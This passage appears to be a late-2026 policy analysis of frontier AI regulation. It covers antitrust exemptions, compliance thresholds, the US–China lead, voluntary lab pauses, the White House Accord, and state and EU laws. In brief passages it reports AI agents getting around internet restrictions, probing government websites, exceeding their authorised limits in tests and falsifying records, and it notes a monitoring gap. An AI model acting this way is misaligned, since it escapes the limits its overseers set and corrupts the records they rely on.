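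Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The president could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets him sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. He would first have to find that national defence or the country's preparedness faced a direct threat. Trump's first administration used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

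Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. On 15 September he responded to the idea of an antitrust exemption, saying he was giving a personal opinion and not naming Anthropic. The Indian Express reported him as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He thought the regulation would create barriers to entry that protected the leading companies from challengers, and that the exemption would make this worse.

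Four weeks earlier, Ferguson had called competition between the same companies "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. This is consistent with his later statement, because a cartel would damage a healthy market. His concern about chips also bears on Huang, who opposes any antitrust relief for the labs. Nvidia has more power over its market than any lab has over its own, and it would sell fewer chips if its customers agreed to slow down.

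The administration has since sided with Ferguson. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This goes well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency had also opened an industry-wide inquiry that includes Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios described it as an inquiry into safety and reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the waiver request cannot have prompted it. Separately, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and have been asking for views on new guidance since February. Clear guidance on AI safety could remove much of the need for a waiver for measures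 short of a joint limit on pace.

### Who would have to comply

The main proposals exempt newcomers, which would be unlikely if the leaders wanted rules to keep them out. Anthropic's June proposal sets thresholds for computing power and company size, including US$500 million of AI revenue. Illinois applies its audit requirement only to companies with revenue above US$500 million. Amodei's November outline would cover frontier companies and leave out smaller ones, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Cohere reported annual recurring revenue of about US$240 million for 2025, so at that size it would have been exempt from both Anthropic's proposed rules and the Illinois audit requirement.

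The computing threshold also leaves out some strong models. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per word × words of training text

where a "word" is really a token, which is often only part of a word. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model that rivalled leading American ones in late 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the 10²⁵ in Anthropic's proposal. Meta's Llama 3.1, the largest open American model of that year, used almost four times the threshold. A rule with this limit would have covered Meta and missed DeepSeek, which is a poor result for safety but hardly what a cartel afraid of cheap Chinese models would design.

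Evidence from other industries suggests that the exemptions matter. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, applies to companies of nearly every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that within a week of the law taking effect in May 2018, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated. Small companies suffered because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. An audit costing US$10 million a year would take 2% of the revenue of a company with sales of US$500 million, but 0.02% for one with sales of US$50 billion.

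Little public data shows what compliance would cost a frontier lab. Anthropic expects to invest US$1 billion or more through its partnership with Accenture, although no law requires it to spend so much. That is at least twice the annual revenue at which Anthropic's own June proposal would start to apply. If a regulator treated Anthropic's arrangements as the minimum for everyone, a company just above the threshold could not afford them. A sensible law would increase the requirements gradually with a company's size and the danger of its models.

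The exemptions are a much better answer to the charge about start-ups than to the charge about large rivals. Meta and SpaceXAI are well above every threshold, and both would have to build things that Anthropic already has. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A rule that raises a company's own costs can still benefit it if its competitors' costs rise more.

Anthropic has also accepted disadvantages that its rivals do not share, including its training delay and its waiting period for new models. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company has moved more than 100 people from its main capability teams to alignment and security, although Diario TI describes most of that move as still to come. A company that only wanted a cartel would have waited for its rivals to act too. But Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent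 commitments, and Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they hinder it.

The capture charge will be easier to judge once SAFA or a regulator makes its first decisions. Gomez would have a strong case if SAFA rejected an open model that independent researchers considered no more dangerous than an approved closed one, or if a waiver covered training schedules and release dates. His case would also be stronger if lawmakers lowered the thresholds after the leading companies had built their compliance teams. Amodei would have a good answer if the same body delayed a Claude or GPT model at real cost to its developer, and if new companies kept growing past US$500 million in revenue after the rules took effect.

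### Would the rules hand the lead to China?

Most of these rules would bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free. In a post quoted by Huang and Isaac, Senator John Cornyn said AI developers could slow down if they liked, but their competitors, "including our nation's adversaries", would not. Trump takes the same view.

How much this matters depends on how large the American lead is. Estimates vary:

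- Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.
- Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.
- In October 2025, Epoch had put the average lag of open models behind the best closed ones at about three months.
- Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2026, cited by Hindustan Times, found a gap in performance of only 2.7% between the top American and Chinese models.

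The last figure is hard to interpret, though it sounds alarming, because a small difference in scores can take months to close. The figure also predates the models that American labs released over the summer and autumn, and test scores do not cover what labs have not yet released.

The effect of a slowdown on the lead is simple to estimate if both sides otherwise advance at their usual speed. Let L be the lead in months, and let a and c be the speeds of American and Chinese progress as fractions of normal. After T months,

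new lead = L − (c − a) × T

Suppose America starts nine months ahead and slows to three-quarters of its normal speed while China does not slow at all. After a year the lead is 9 − 0.25 × 12 = 6 months, and it disappears after three years. A modest slowdown therefore seems acceptable for a year, but not indefinitely unless something also slows China.

Amodei wants export controls on China. In his reply to the open-model letter, he argued that China cannot build better models than America without American hardware, because it makes too few advanced chips itself. He would ban sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese AI companies and crack down on smuggling. He would also ban industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. He thinks distillation cannot put China ahead but can bring Chinese labs to within a few months of American ones.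 In his November essay, he supports three export-control bills in Congress, according to thezvi. Diario TI reports that he also wants to limit China's remote access to data centres.

If he is right about distillation, slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, because the Chinese labs would have weaker models to copy. If Chinese progress fell to 90% of its normal speed in the example, the lead after a year would be 7.2 months instead of 6.

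This reply has two weak points. First, America has not kept the controls as tight as Amodei wants. In July the government was allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers with a 25% surcharge, although the official in charge called the quantity trivial. The newer Blackwell chips remained banned. Second, China has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it in second place while its rival cuts off its supply of chips. The Global Times has described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold China back, and The American Conservative suspects that coordination with China would also protect American labs from cheap Chinese models.

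Still, the two policies can coexist. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents while American chip controls were still in force, and Amodei welcomed the agreement in a footnote. A country can also want a hotline or a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons without accepting a limit on its own progress, since it would suffer from an accident wherever the accident began.

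Anthropic's delay will provide a little evidence on whether Chinese progress depends on American progress, and a longer slowdown by several labs would provide more. If Chinese labs kept closing the gap at their usual speed while American labs slowed down, and did so without smuggled chips or distillation, Cornyn's objection would be hard to answer and any binding limit on pace would need China's agreement first. If Chinese progress slowed within a few months of American progress, Chinese labs would appear to depend on American models more than their test scores suggest, and America could safely be more cautious than its politicians think.

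## Whether voluntary commitments hold without law

Anthropic postponed its winter training run although no law required it to, and OpenAI had already held back models several times since July. These decisions are good evidence for leaving safety to the labs. But Anthropic also provided some of the best evidence against this approach in February 2026, when it gave up a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

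### What OpenAI stopped, and when

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI said it used the time to isolate its training systems better, tighten network controls and expand monitoring.

By then OpenAI also had reason to be cautious about its next model, GPT-6 Astra, which had taken no part in the attack. Early tests suggested that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules, and on 7 August the company said it was slowing work on the model. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

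OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and trained on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Many other jobs waited until staff could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. AFP reported that Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI said it was slowing down.

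Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not immediately join OpenAI's two-week pause. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If OpenAI led by three months, the pause would have cut its lead by about 15%.

The second pause came in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different problem: agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

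On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Sacks could reasonably add that OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason, since an agent that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell.

| Restraint in 2026 | Stated reason | Before or after an incident? |
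|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | To secure its training systems | After the Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI's slower work on GPT-6 Astra | Astra might be dangerously good at hacking | Before release, but weeks after the attack |
| OpenAI's September pause | To add safeguards | After agents had again gone where they should not |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Before release |
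| Meta's delay of its Muse agent | Safety and security work | Before release |
| Anthropic's delay of its next training run | More time for safety | No particular incident |

Three of the six restraints were based on work done before a release, so the labs do more than react to accidents. But each lab decided for itself when it had done enough, and most of these delays lasted only weeks. None of them shows what a lab would do if fixing a fault took a year and a rival was about to overtake it.

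### The pledge Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic dropped this commitment in a revision that took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might become less safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company replaced its old pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, which outsiders could check. METR has since reviewed parts of two of the reports.

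Anthropic revised the pledge in response to competition, not an accident, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. Its reasoning was almost the same as Amodei's case for regulation. A promise to stop alone is not worth much if competition keeps a lab from doing so. The revision therefore supports his argument for a law, but it also gives people a reason to be wary of Anthropic's other promises, since the company abandoned this one as its models came closer to the dangers it was meant to address. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change openly, and no public evidence shows that it broke the old pledge while it was in force.

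Under a rule that labs pause only when they have a significant lead, neither of two level labs would pause, although that is when each is under the most pressure to cut corners. A promise to pause if named rivals also pause, with evaluators checking all of them, would work better between equals.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This partially answers Sacks, who says that companies should not build what they cannot control. But Amodei names no test result that would convince Anthropic of this, and the people it would have to convince have a great deal of money invested in continuing.

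Earlier promises have had mixed results. In 2023 President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had made public, so a company that kept good security secret would also have scored low.

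At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by February 2025. xAI published a draft on time, but missed its own May deadline for the final version and released it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its safety documentation weeks later, too late to be much help to anyone deciding whether to trust the model on the day it came out. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

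### The text of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Jensen Huang, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos.

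The text takes up one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways.
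2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and see that problems are fixed.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the first three layers and make sure that the company deals with any problems.

The first layer covers training as well as release, so it would apply to an internal test like the one in July.

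The third layer is weaker than it looks because an auditor who checks whether controls operate "as intended" accepts the company's intention as the standard. If a lab designs its monitoring to read 5% of its agents' messages and the software reliably does so, the control is working as intended, even if the agents plan an attack in the other 95%. A good auditor would point out this gap, but the accord does not require the company to monitor more. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Each company can choose its own auditor, an arrangement that made auditors lenient in Gujarat.

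The board committee's independence will depend on who controls the company. Musk and Zuckerberg dominate their companies, and directors who can lose their seats for objecting may object less often.

The accord's vagueness helps explain how people who disagree about regulation could all sign it. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced by The Western Journal. Amodei wrote in November that it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories agreed it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law, and said they would carry them out whether or not they were required to.

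### Who could enforce the accord

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* points out. Congress has not passed it, and it contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

Trump has nevertheless assigned officials to follow it up. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that on 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Clayton. Its other leaders are Ferguson of the FTC, the Pentagon's technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was previously managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they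 have 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities.

At its first meeting, the task force asked the president's council of science and technology advisers to study three areas, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Sacks, who opposes a mandatory slowdown, co-chairs the council.

Clayton sounds less relaxed than Trump. In an interview reported by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he said of AI that hacks into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He said the task force was considering compulsory incident reports. His example was Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website during tests between May and August. The government told Anthropic to help the affected organisations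 repair their systems. Clayton could give that instruction without a new law, but only because he knew about the incident.

Existing law gives the accord some indirect force in three ways:

- **Consumer protection.** The FTC can act against a company that deceives customers about its own practices. For a first offence it usually obtains an order, and fines follow if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and paid US$5 billion in 2019 for violating it.
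- **Negligence.** Voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, according to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026). The victim of an attack by an AI agent could ask why the lab had no outside auditor when six of the biggest companies had promised to hire one.
- **Securities law.** Anthropic now has public shareholders, who can sue if it misleads them about something important to the share price, and its safety controls could qualify.

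All three work better when the promise is precise. A company that misses its own deadline for hiring an auditor has plainly broken its promise, but one that promised "robust" controls can argue for years about what that means.

### What the signatories have done by December

The companies first accepted deadlines on 3 December, when they met members of the task force. The Standard reported that they agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

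The companies will hire auditors a month before they settle the minimum standards, so at first the auditors will have little to check the controls against. The official definition of the "critical areas" that the controls must cover is also unfinished, according to 董. The task force is due to report around 1 February, the day after the last of these deadlines, so it will have seen very little of how the accord works when it recommends whether law should replace it.

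Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. The forum has never been able to punish its members. Regular meetings to agree on standards also carry some antitrust risk, as Crowell & Moring points out, since customers are already suing several of the companies.

Some of the work began before the December meeting. Anthropic already had arrangements with METR and Accenture, and OpenAI had signed up four groups of assessors, although neither company's arrangements cover everything in the accord. Meta had announced in August that its independent directors would approve its criteria for releasing models. The accord's easiest promise to check is that each company will name an auditor by 31 December.

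### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of what labs promise legally binding. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to US$1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

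SB 53 requires a lab to follow its published framework, but the lab can rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause even if the pledge had been part of its California framework.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that its framework required for a model so capable of hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The dispute shows that labs have a perverse incentive to write their promises loosely when they expect the state to enforce them. A minimum standard set by someone else would therefore help.

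SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the July attack fell outside the definition, although METR found agents falsifying records. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how far state law applies in such cases.

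New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires similar plans from large developers, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The legislature's version had fines of up to US$10 million for a first violation and US$30 million for later ones, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the maximum fines down to US$1 million and US$3 million, and the final law does not include the ban.

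Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly outside audits from 2028. This is the closest any state has come to making the accord's third layer compulsory.

In October, California enacted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, Crowell & Moring reports. Under AB 1405, auditors enrol with the state, and people can report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 grew out of a proposal for the state to approve private organisations that verify AI systems. An early version would have given developers whose systems passed verification some protection against injury lawsuits, which is the kind of exchange that Huang objects to. Labs do not have to hire an auditor just because the state keeps a register, so these laws will matter most if California later requires audits or if signatories of the accord choose auditors from the state's list.

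### Europe's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in Anthropic's June proposal.

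The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | What officials or auditors check | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
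|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Whether a lab publishes and follows its safety framework, and reports incidents | Attorney general | US$1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar plans and faster incident reports | Attorney general, with a new state office overseeing labs | US$3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety plans, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | Attorney general | Civil action by the attorney general |
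| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | The auditors and verification organisations | State authorities | Mainly loss of official standing |
| EU AI Act | Model evaluations, risk reduction, security and incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is US$1 million, which Meta took in every 2.6 minutes in 2025, when its revenue was US$201 billion. The European maximum for Meta would be about US$6 billion. A small fine can still hurt a large company if it comes with a lawsuit and bad publicity, but it will not offset the value of releasing a leading model two months early.

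The European rules apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so a model used only inside an American lab may not be covered. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to assess risks during development as well, but signing is voluntary. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### Who backed these laws and who fought them

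In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Musk supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the next year. OpenAI asked Newsom to let labs meet California's requirements by following the European code or an agreement with a federal agency. Andreessen Horowitz argued that state laws on developing AI could unconstitutionally burden trade between states. After New York agreed on its weaker law, Anthropic and OpenAI spoke in favour of it but also asked for a federal one. In Europe, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code of practice. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty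 and went beyond the Act.

These positions mostly match what the leaders said in September 2026. Musk has supported regulation more than his doubts about officials might suggest. OpenAI has changed the most, from opposing compulsory audits in 2024 to asking for independent assessments two years later.

### The FRONTIER Act and the attempt to override the states

OpenAI also backs the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the bill would require frontier labs to admit embedded outside evaluators. According to Crowell & Moring, it also covers internal risk management and corporate governance, much like the accord. The bill was still before Congress in late October. If it does not pass by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

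Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She would add measurement standards, a way to report failures outside the company, and a duty to fix them. Under the accord, companies promise to fix problems, but each company's own board is responsible for making sure this happens. A statute could give that responsibility to someone the company cannot dismiss.

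The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called it an important step, according to Fortune (2026). The administration has been firmer about limiting state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House (2026) asked Congress in a national policy framework to override many of those laws, but Congress had not done so by July.

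An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules stand unless Congress or a court removes them. The companies' complaint about having to follow different rules in fifty states is fair, but a federal law that replaced SB 53 and SB 315 with something like the accord would leave labs with fewer binding duties than they have now. If Congress overrides the states first and promises federal standards later, opponents of regulation will have little reason to help write those standards.

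### Where the political money went

The largest AI campaign fund, Leading the Future, said it had raised US$125 million in 2025, including pledges. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and his wife Anna. The Brockmans also gave US$25 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump group. In February 2026 Anthropic gave US$20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to spend US$65 million on state elections. These sums date from before the spring primaries and exclude later donations.

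Anthropic's donation fits what Amodei says in public. Andreessen Horowitz is consistent too, since it has long argued for regulating how people use AI and for keeping states from regulating its development. Meta's spending is harder to classify. Zuckerberg says competition and liability already give labs enough reason to be careful, and Meta has spent heavily to elect state politicians who are friendly to the industry. The spending is consistent with opposing new rules, but a company that relied on existing law alone would have less need to influence lawmakers.

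The clearest tension is at OpenAI. Leading the Future, a fund the Brockmans have donated to, campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, even though OpenAI had welcomed the law's final version. The Brockmans' donations are personal, and the fund says it wants one national framework instead of separate state laws, as OpenAI does. But Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI, and he and Altman jointly proposed limits on superintelligence in November. If the fund supports the FRONTIER Act in the next Congress, his money will support the binding rules his company has asked for. If it attacks the bill's sponsors as it attacked Bores, lawmakers will have good reason to doubt how much OpenAI wants those rules.
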